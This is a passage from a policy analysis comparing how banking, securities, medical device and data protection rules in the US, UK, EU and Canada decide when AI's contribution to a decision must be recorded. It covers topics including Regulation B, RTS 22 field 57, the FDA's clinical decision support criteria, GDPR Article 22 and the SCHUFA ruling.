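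State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have produced their own material. This matters because most American banks have well below $30 billion in assets. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can apply existing tools to AI without new federal rules. Examiners can use such tools to judge a bank's controls, but their ability to reconstruct a particular loan decision depends on what records the bank kept.

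### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators also tie record-keeping to models, but their definitions of a model cover more AI. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

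| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to calculate capital requirements using their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind |
| Ranking | Exposure and purpose, with inherent risk considered alongside | Materiality and complexity | A risk rating based on quantitative and qualitative factors, including autonomy and effects on customers |
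| AI | Generative and agentic AI excluded | No exclusion; poor explainability or possible bias can raise complexity | Definition expressly includes AI and machine learning |

A language model that summarizes loan applications is outside the American guidance. It can count as a model in the UK, because the output need not be a number, and Canada's definition covers it by name. The UK statement also treats fixed rules differently. Under it, banks should consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to complex rule-based tools that materially affect business decisions, even if those tools are not models.

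The British and Canadian rankings can take more account of applicants' interests. A UK bank can measure materiality partly by the number of customers a model affects, so the emergency loan model would rank as much more material than it does by value. A Canadian institution considers the effects on customers directly. But both regimes still rely on inventories and ratings. A Canadian bank could rate its summarizing tool as high-risk and validate it every year, yet have no record of which summary an officer read before she refused a loan.

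### Reasons for refusing credit

In lending, the duty to explain a single decision comes from anti-discrimination law. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The duty applies however much AI contributed to the decision, unlike some state consumer laws that also cover lenders. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* points out that a tool's exclusion from SR 26-2 does not affect the duty. A model's complexity does not excuse a lender from complying, and a lender can't give a reason from a generic list if it does not reflect the actual basis for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance in May 2025, but Regulation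 B did not change at that time.

The official commentary on Regulation B directly addresses cases where a credit score contributes only part of the decision. If the score alone leads a lender to refuse credit, the stated reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score falls in a middle band that does not settle the decision, and an officer then assesses and refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

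Suppose a model scores a car loan applicant in the middle band because she has opened several credit cards this year. An officer then reviews the file and refuses the loan because her income barely covers her existing debts. The notice should give both reasons, but it need not identify which came from the model and which from the officer, or which mattered more.

The notice therefore states the reasons for a decision but not who or what supplied them. Like the Canadian duty to give reasons, it doesn't cover applicants who get what they asked for.

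Another part of Regulation B fills some of this gap. Lenders must keep each application and any recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months if it is for consumer credit. This seems to include an AI summary that an officer read to decide on a loan, whether she approved or refused it. The rule works as a contribution test that is easy to meet, because it depends on whether the lender used the output, not on how much the output mattered. An auditor could compare the saved summary with the application and see what the summary left out, but not whether the officer had noticed.

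Regulatory Council recommends that internal auditors sample refusals to which AI contributed and check whether the stated reasons match the actual ones. This is a good test, but the bank must first be able to find those refusals, and a refusal notice need not mention AI. The bank therefore needs at least to mark each file on which an officer used the tool.

### Naming the trader or the algorithm

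EU securities law requires investment firms to identify, in their report of each trade, the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for carrying it out. The requirement appears in *Article 26 Obligation to report transactions*, a page from the European Securities and Markets Authority. The detailed rule is in a technical standard, RTS 22, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. According to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the firm enters the person or algorithm in field 57 of the report only when it made the decision for itself or for a client who had given it discretion to invest.

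These records are meant to help detect market abuse, so their main reader is a regulator. According to the recitals of *RTS 22* (2016), firms should use unique and consistent identifiers. A regulator can then gather all the trades that firms attribute to one algorithm and look for signs of manipulation. Each entry is tiny, but many together can reveal a pattern, much as stored predictions reveal a faulty loan model.

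Field 57 takes one identifier, so firms need a rule for shared decisions. When several people make an investment decision, the firm names the person with primary responsibility. When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the firm uses criteria it has set in advance to determine which of them was primarily responsible. But the RTS 22 article on investment decisions has no rule for a person and an algorithm deciding together.

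The EU's newer rule for crypto-assets does cover that case. Article 8, which Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) reproduces, requires a provider to record whichever of the two is primarily responsible for the decision.

Suppose an algorithm at a crypto-asset firm proposes buying 100 units of a token for a client who has given the firm discretion. A portfolio manager reduces the order to 60 units and approves it. If the firm assigns primary responsibility to whoever sets the final amount, the "primary responsibility" field in the record names the manager and omits the algorithm that chose the token. On a busier day, she approves a proposal within seconds, and the firm decides that the algorithm was primarily responsible, so the field omits her. Neither entry shows that both contributed, and the first doesn't show that she cut the order by 40%.

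If a firm always named the manager, it would also be harder for the regulator to find patterns, because many of the algorithm's trades would be recorded under her name. Recording both identifiers and marking which was primarily responsible would avoid this with little extra work, though it still would not measure how much each contributed.

Tools that only advise may never appear in field 57. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a related EU rule on algorithmic trading, describes investment decision algorithms as ones that determine which financial instrument to buy or sell. A language model that summarizes a company's accounts for a fund manager does not do that, so the manager's name goes in the field even if she relied completely on the summary and never opened the accounts.

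The RTS 22 article has applied since January 3, 2018, and Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* lists no changes to the current version. The reporting system around it is likely to change. In July 2026, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* recommended a single framework in which firms would report each transaction once instead of under several overlapping laws.

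ESMA also plans to exempt more transactions that do little to help detect market abuse. It would shorten the default period for correcting old reports from five years to three but keep the five-year record-keeping requirement. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* adds that ESMA would give certain RTS 22 fields lower priority and discourage national regulators from acting on errors in them.

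ESMA's principle for these cuts is to keep the data that supervisors use and reconsider data of marginal value. By that standard, the case for field 57 depends on whether one name is enough to trace abuse when a person and an algorithm chose the trade together.

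## Medical device rules and the clinician's ability to check

Securities law mostly does not address software that only advises. US medical device law has a test designed for such software. The test depends on whether the professional receiving the advice can check it.

A doctor who looks up a drug dose in a textbook can see where the figure comes from, compare it with her patient's weight and kidney function, and decide that it doesn't fit. Regulators leave the textbook alone because the doctor is exercising her own judgment. But she can't check a machine's potassium reading by looking at the blood sample, so someone else has to make sure that the machine works. She can use advisory software like the textbook if it shows her which guideline it followed and how it applies to her patient, but if it gives only an answer, she has to take it on trust, like the potassium reading.

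The same reasoning suggests who should keep the records. A doctor who can check the advice can also give her own reasons for following it, so the patient's chart should be enough to explain the decision. If she can't check it, part of the explanation depends on how the product works, and the manufacturer should keep records of how it designed the product and how the product fails.

### The four criteria

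Congress wrote this distinction into law in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains its reading of the law in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

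1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
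4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is a device. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or caregivers, who may not have the training to check the advice.

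The fourth criterion requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations. To meet it, the manufacturer should, according to the FDA, identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about her patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The software can be complex, since the FDA includes machine learning among the methods a manufacturer might describe. But software for an urgent decision fails this criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

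### What changed in 2026

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. That guidance, as reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, allowed software to offer a doctor a list of options, ranked or unranked. Software failed the criterion if it gave a single diagnosis or treatment, calculated a risk score for a specific disease, or supported an urgent decision. The FDA reasoned that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), and that a single answer makes this more likely than a list does.

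Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute and held back innovation. The FDA issued replacement guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

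Under the revision, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Two FDA officials explained in a webinar that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion (Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The FDA also relaxed its advice on explaining the algorithm. In 2022 it recommended summarizing the software's logic or methods, but it now recommends summarizing the general approach, which could include the logic, in as much detail as suits the user.

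The table gives some of the FDA's current examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The software in the first row is legally not a device. In the other rows, the software on the left gives a single output, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce the medical device rules for it.

| Outside FDA enforcement | Regulated as a device | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs and identifies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without making the full studies available | Disclosure |
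| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings, with a recommended diagnosis | Also analyzes the image to produce the findings | Input |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and medical history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |

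In the first row, only the manufacturer of the depression software has to keep a device manufacturer's records, because it disclosed less. Yet a doctor who never opens the studies relies just as heavily on the chemotherapy ranking as on the depression ranking. The difference in record-keeping makes sense if disclosure leads doctors to check the studies. Otherwise, the chemotherapy software has as much influence and leaves less evidence of it.

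Hospital versions of the housing office's five tasks would fare differently under these criteria. A summary of a patient's record could be exempt, since the FDA lists patient summaries among its examples. The software should tell the doctor if an expected input is missing, but this warning would not reveal a letter the software had received and left out of the summary. A recommendation could be exempt if the doctor can see its basis, whether she spends an hour on it or accepts it with a click. A score she saw later would have the same status as one she saw at the start, because the criteria do not depend on when she formed her own view.

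The queue and the filter are harder to classify. The Cures Act separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, so the manufacturer of a tool that orders a waiting list might argue that the tool is administrative. If a filter removes a patient from the list, the doctor never sees that patient's name, so nothing prompts her to review the reason.

### Being able to check and checking

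A busy doctor may never open the guideline behind a recommendation, even if it is one click away. The software still meets the fourth criterion, which concerns what the manufacturer intends and makes possible.

The FDA recognizes in its guidance that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the software did not prompt her. It therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It also advises manufacturers to put the most important information first, and notes that some manufacturers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations in practice. These measures make checking easier but do not provide evidence that a particular doctor checked, and the guidance does not include a recommendation that she record it.

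The 2026 revision weakened this answer. The FDA kept its definition of automation bias and its concern about urgent decisions, but dropped the passage on why a single answer is riskier than a list. Allowing single answers is reasonable in that, if only one antibiotic is suitable, adding two worse ones to satisfy a regulator would not help the doctor. But she may need to check whether only one is suitable. Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice can estimate how often they accept a wrong answer, but can't show whether a particular doctor did so with a particular patient.

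### The international grid and Europe's Rule 11

Other regulators give less weight to checking. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from around the world, published a grid that ranks medical software by impact, with Category IV the highest. One axis is the seriousness of the patient's condition, and the other is the significance of the software's information to the health care decision. The grid therefore combines a stakes test with a contribution test.

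| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs care | I | I | II |
| Drives care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Software "informs" if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering immediate or near-term action. It "drives" if it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or guides the next step, including through triage. It "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its output to act immediately or soon.

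Two of the forum's examples concern skin lesions that may be cancerous. One product analyzes the lesion's structure and identifies it as malignant or benign. It belongs in Category IV because it diagnoses a critical condition. The other photographs the lesion and monitors its growth, adding to the information a clinician uses to make the diagnosis. It belongs in Category III because it drives the management of the same critical condition, which is a smaller contribution than diagnosing it.

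The forum acknowledges that transparency to the user affects safety, but transparency does not change a product's category. The lesion software in Category IV would stay there even if it came with a full explanation of every result. The user's ability to notice a mistake affects the category indirectly, through the seriousness of the condition. For a serious condition that is not normally urgent, for instance, the forum assumes the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation.

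The grid is a common vocabulary and has no legal force of its own. IMDRF (2025) has since published a longer document with examples of how particular software features relate to risk. The FDA still refers manufacturers to the 2014 grid, although on January 7, 2026, it withdrew related guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

The EU's equivalent, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, is binding. Under the text adopted in 2017, medical device software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is normally in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

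Rule 11 has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The chemotherapy software that is exempt in the US would probably be at least Class IIa in Europe, because doctors use its ranking to choose a treatment. The European rule therefore avoids the odd result that better disclosure leads to fewer records. But it also makes manufacturers go through device regulation for software that works much like a textbook, which could discourage useful products.

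### What manufacturers record

Once software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to keep files on the product's design, testing and complaints. These files can show which patients' data the manufacturer used for testing or whether several hospitals have complained about the same fault. But they cover the product as a whole, like a bank's file on a model, so a patient will learn little from them about her own diagnosis.

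Adverse event reports are closer to individual decisions. US rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that its device "may have caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

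This contribution test is easy to meet in principle. Nobody has to prove that the device caused the injury, and user error counts, so a doctor's misreading of a correct output can be reportable. But a report is required only if someone suspects the device and there was a serious outcome or a malfunction that could lead to one. Suppose software wrongly suggests that a patient's chest pain is harmless, her doctor agrees, and she has a heart attack a week later. A report is likely only if someone remembers the software and wonders whether it influenced the doctor. If the doctor would have sent her home anyway, the software may not have contributed.

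### How well the reports capture AI's role

The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) provides the clearest evidence on whether they show AI's role. It reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them (25%), the problem was potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell whether the AI had contributed, even for a reader who knew that the device used it.

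Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The location of the event was missing from every report, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The two reports classified as deaths both concerned a blood glucose monitor, and neither attributed the death to the device.

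One of the injuries in the same data followed a heart analysis that wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The manufacturer later concluded that an analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and colleagues consider the label "injury" inaccurate because the device did not cause the event. But the rule covers user error, so a report was probably appropriate. The database has no way to separate the software's contribution from the analyst's.

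How people use a device seems to matter a great deal for safety. Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, studied 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning. According to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. Problems with human use made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients than of all events. To understand those events, an investigator would need to know what the clinician saw and did, which a file on the algorithm would not show.

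Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for US reports and European safety notices on 903 AI devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024 and found neither for 826. Only 52 had a US report. Some of the devices with neither may be very safe, and others may have few users. But an AI device can also mislead doctors without anyone recognizing it as an event to report. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reports can't be used to reliably estimate how often AI devices cause harm.

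Even a diligent hospital would miss some faults because errors in a predicted probability show up only across many cases, as with a bank's default scores. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on a device's performance and on changes in how hospitals use it.

The number of products is growing quickly. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by June 2026 (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The list excludes exempt software, which the device reporting rules do not cover.

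### Billing codes and the patient's chart

A hospital's bill sometimes shows that AI was used in a patient's care. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three categories for this purpose. The AMA's panel revised the category definitions in May 2026.

Assistive software gives a doctor clinically relevant data without producing a score, a classification or a conclusion of its own. It might highlight part of an image for her to interpret. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to her. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion itself, and it has three levels. At the first, a doctor must accept or reject the software's recommendation. At the second, she has a chance to stop an action before it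 happens. At the third, the software acts and continues unless she intervenes.

These categories distinguish levels of software contribution more finely than the FDA's criteria do, but they describe what the software does in general. A doctor might study an augmentative score for ten minutes or barely glance at it, and the category would be the same. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* also reports that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software.

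The panel has accepted 43 codes classified under this system, for the code years 2021 to 2028. A hospital's claim with one of these codes is evidence that it used that kind of software. But much of the work is billed under ordinary codes. For example, a doctor who considers a risk score during an office visit can bill for the visit with a code that does not record the score.

None of these regimes requires the patient's chart to say that a doctor used AI. The FDA's guidance covers the regulatory status of software, the reporting rules cover harmful events and malfunctions, and Rule 11 and the international grid classify products. The AMA's Appendix S comes closest, because a doctor has to interpret assistive output and write a report, but the report does not have to name the software. Other laws can add duties. Texas, for example, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose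 this to their patients, but that disclosure duty does not itself require them to record what the software produced. The EU AI Act's separate logging duty applies to event logs rather than patient charts.

This gap weakens the adverse event rules too. When a patient is harmed, investigators will probably start with her chart. If it doesn't mention the software, they may never ask whether the software contributed, and the manufacturer may never hear of the case. A short entry with the product's name, version and output would help them investigate its role. The entry would be just as useful for exempt software, since a doctor can follow bad advice from a product whether or not the FDA considers it a device.

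### One radiologist or two

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows a different weakness in a test based on checking. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of about 106,000 women in which software scored the mammograms in one group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's output.

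Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists worked without it, without producing more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

All three systems of device regulation would cover the software. In the US, it fails the first criterion for exemption because it analyzes a medical image, and a good explanation of its output would not change that. Under the international framework, it drives clinical management, which includes triage, so it would be in Category III if breast cancer counts as a critical condition. It also falls under the EU's Rule 11 because it provides information for a diagnostic decision. The FDA treats follow-up software differently if it reads only the patient's records. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists options after a mammogram. It is a device because the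 manufacturer discloses too little about the inputs, the validation data and the reasons for each recommendation, and it might have been exempt with better disclosure.

Suppose AI software gives a woman's mammogram a score of 7, and as a result one radiologist reads it instead of two. The radiologist sees nothing wrong, and a year later the woman learns that she has cancer. The radiologist could check the image for herself, so she had the independence that the FDA looks for in its fourth criterion. But the AI had helped determine how much human checking the image received, and however careful the radiologist was, she could not show what a second reader would have seen.

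The case might not produce an adverse event report either. A woman with a score of 7 can still have cancer, so the software may have worked as its manufacturer intended. The single reading may have contributed to the delay, but a report is unlikely unless someone suspects that it did. The chart might show that only one radiologist read the image, but not that the score was the reason.

A useful record would need only the score, the cut-off for a second reading, the software version and the number of radiologists who read the image. The screening system could save all four without taking up the radiologists' time. The screening program could then count the cancers that appeared later among women who scored 9, just below the cut-off, and decide whether their mammograms should have a second reader too.

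## Recording only when AI replaces human judgment

Under US medical device law, software can be exempt from regulation if a doctor could check its advice. Under European, British and Californian privacy law, the special duties for automated decisions do not apply if a person really took part in the decision, however much the AI helped. This is the narrowest contribution test, because it covers only AI that has replaced a human decision-maker.

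The main argument for recording only when AI replaces human judgment is that a responsible human already protects the person affected. A caseworker deciding a housing application can notice that a letter is missing, call the applicant and defend her reasons on appeal. When software decides alone, none of this happens unless the law requires it, so lawmakers have good reason to apply the extra duties to those decisions.

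A narrow test should also be easy to apply. An office can usually tell whether anyone looks at a case before the decision is sent. It can determine this once for each process, without ever having to ask caseworkers how much a score influenced them.

A broader test might also cover ordinary office software. A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income and a search box that finds her file both contribute to a housing decision. Some commenters on the California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA) draft rules warned that even a narrowed definition could cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and programs that calculate routine bonuses, according to the agency's replies in *FSOR Appendix B*.

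### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behavior. The current EU version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

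Article 22 therefore covers a decision only if it meets both a stakes test and a contribution test. Software's choice of when to send an appointment reminder fails the stakes test, and a serious decision that a human genuinely makes fails the contribution test.

In guidelines adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely," which would exclude any decision involving a human. Under the guidelines, human involvement excludes a decision only if it is meaningful and more than a token review.

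In some decisions, AI plainly replaces human judgment. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, concerns software that suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

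Read as a prohibition, Article 22 applies whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission has tried to alter that reading, but the article appears not to have changed. In October 2026, Rijo still gave the original wording as the law in force.

### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued the most important ruling on partial contribution, *OQ v Land Hessen*, in 2023. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

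The court disagreed with that last point, holding that a calculated probability can be a "decision" because the GDPR uses the word broadly. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The score also had a significant effect, since the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

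The court was trying to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain that logic because it wouldn't know it.

This reasoning treats the score as the decision, so it matters whether a person took part in calculating it. A loan officer did not, even if she read the whole application and signed the refusal. Her work counts only if it makes the outcome depend less on the score. By the same logic, an AI recommendation to refuse housing could itself be a decision if caseworkers almost always follow it.

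SCHUFA thus moves the EU's test some way toward measuring how much AI contributed, by looking at a pattern across cases. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applications with low scores, the score seems to determine the result. If the bank refuses 600, that is much harder to argue. The court set no percentage, and even 980 refusals would not prove that officers deferred to the score, since careful officers might have refused the same people without it.

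Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank follows it closely but only information when another treats it as one factor among several. A credit agency would have to know how its customers use its scores to know its own duties.

The ruling may also have less force inside a single organization. The court was worried about circumvention in a case with three parties, where the party that dealt with the applicant did not have the information. A housing office that runs its own tool can get the information, so the same worry does not arise. The court's broad reading of "decision" could still apply to the office.

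### Britain's 2025 Act and the draft guidance

UK law has moved away from the EU's. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Since February 5, 2026, organizations may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

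The Act also defines "solely": a decision qualifies if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, gives five criteria for involvement that is meaningful. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
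- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

In the ICO's example of real human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The example is reasonable, but a manager who signs every warning the system proposes could describe her work in the same way.

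At the housing office, the draft covers more than its narrow wording suggests, most clearly when the filter removes applications. No caseworker sees those applications, so each removal is a solely automated decision about housing, unless the software only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance.

A rule to record decisions only when AI replaces human judgment could also cover how a queue is ordered. In the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency, and using that ranking to triage them without meaningful human involvement counts as automated decision-making. A housing caseworker may read every file carefully but have no say in who waits longest. The ICO advises organizations to identify the decision, its effect and the human's role together, since misidentifying the decision can lead to mistakes about the other two.

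Whether the rules cover the recommendation depends on whether the caseworker reviewed it carefully or simply clicked to accept it. The rules don't cover the later score if she reached her first view properly and still thinks for herself once she sees the score. The summary is harder to classify. The ICO considers that using AI to summarize a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect in most cases, but a one-page summary of an application may be all that a caseworker reads.

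None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from March 31 to May 29, and its list of guidance in development schedules the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), though its publications still use the initials "ICO". On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

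A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also on the way, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the code will be informed by a call for evidence on AI agents, which includes logging among its subjects.

### California's "substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 1, 2027. They cover businesses, which could include a large private landlord but not a public housing office. A business falls under the rules when the technology it uses replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire her.

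Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Like Colorado's test of whether AI was more than a minor factor, that wording would have covered much of the help AI gives a human. In its replies to comments, the CPPA defended the narrower wording by arguing that using the technology without human involvement is riskier. It also said the rules were consistent with approaches elsewhere, including the EU's, and balanced consumers' privacy against flexibility for businesses.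 The agency had removed all references to artificial intelligence, partly to simplify implementation, but the rules still cover AI when it replaces human judgment.

Some commenters thought the wording was still too broad and wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems. The agency answered that the statute does not limit it to "solely" automated decisions. Other commenters argued that the change ignored automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency declined, reasoning that analyzing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. That requirement addresses reviewers who do no work, but not those who read everything and still defer to the machine.

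The agency was firmer about simple tools. The rules exempt some of them, but only if they don't replace human decision-making. Commenters also wanted an exemption for the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused because it thought the duties should apply if a business used the software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

### What a covered organization must document

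None of these regimes centers on a decision record. In the EU, an organization must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences of those decisions. The Court of Justice added in February 2025 that the organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organization that believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to the regulator or a court instead of refusing to answer.

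A general description of the software won't meet that standard for an individual applicant. The organization would need to know which of her data went into the software, what result came out and what cut-off applied, so in practice it needs an event log.

The British safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The same log makes each easier to provide, because a person reconsidering a case has to know what the system did with it. In California, a business must carry out a risk assessment, give notice before it uses the technology, answer access requests and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The risk assessment and notice describe the system and how the business uses it, much as a detailed inventory entry would, but answering an access request requires information about one person.

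These duties apply where no human meaningfully took part, so they have little to do with what a human thought. Once a person is meaningfully involved, the special rules no longer apply, even though a record of how that person used the output would be most informative then. General data protection law still applies in the EU and the UK. An applicant can ask for the personal data an office holds about her, which could include a stored score, but she may not learn how the caseworker interpreted it.

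### A manager and a shortlist

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. An AI tool ranks them and shortlists ten. The hiring manager glances at the list and a minute later invites all ten to interview. She has the authority to change the list, and the company describes the tool as decision support.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realizing it. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls résumé screening and candidate ranking a textbook example of automated decision-making.

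All three regimes would probably treat the company's rejections as automated:

| | Why the glance fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A token review does not count as human involvement | The rejections are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them or the applicants explicitly consented |
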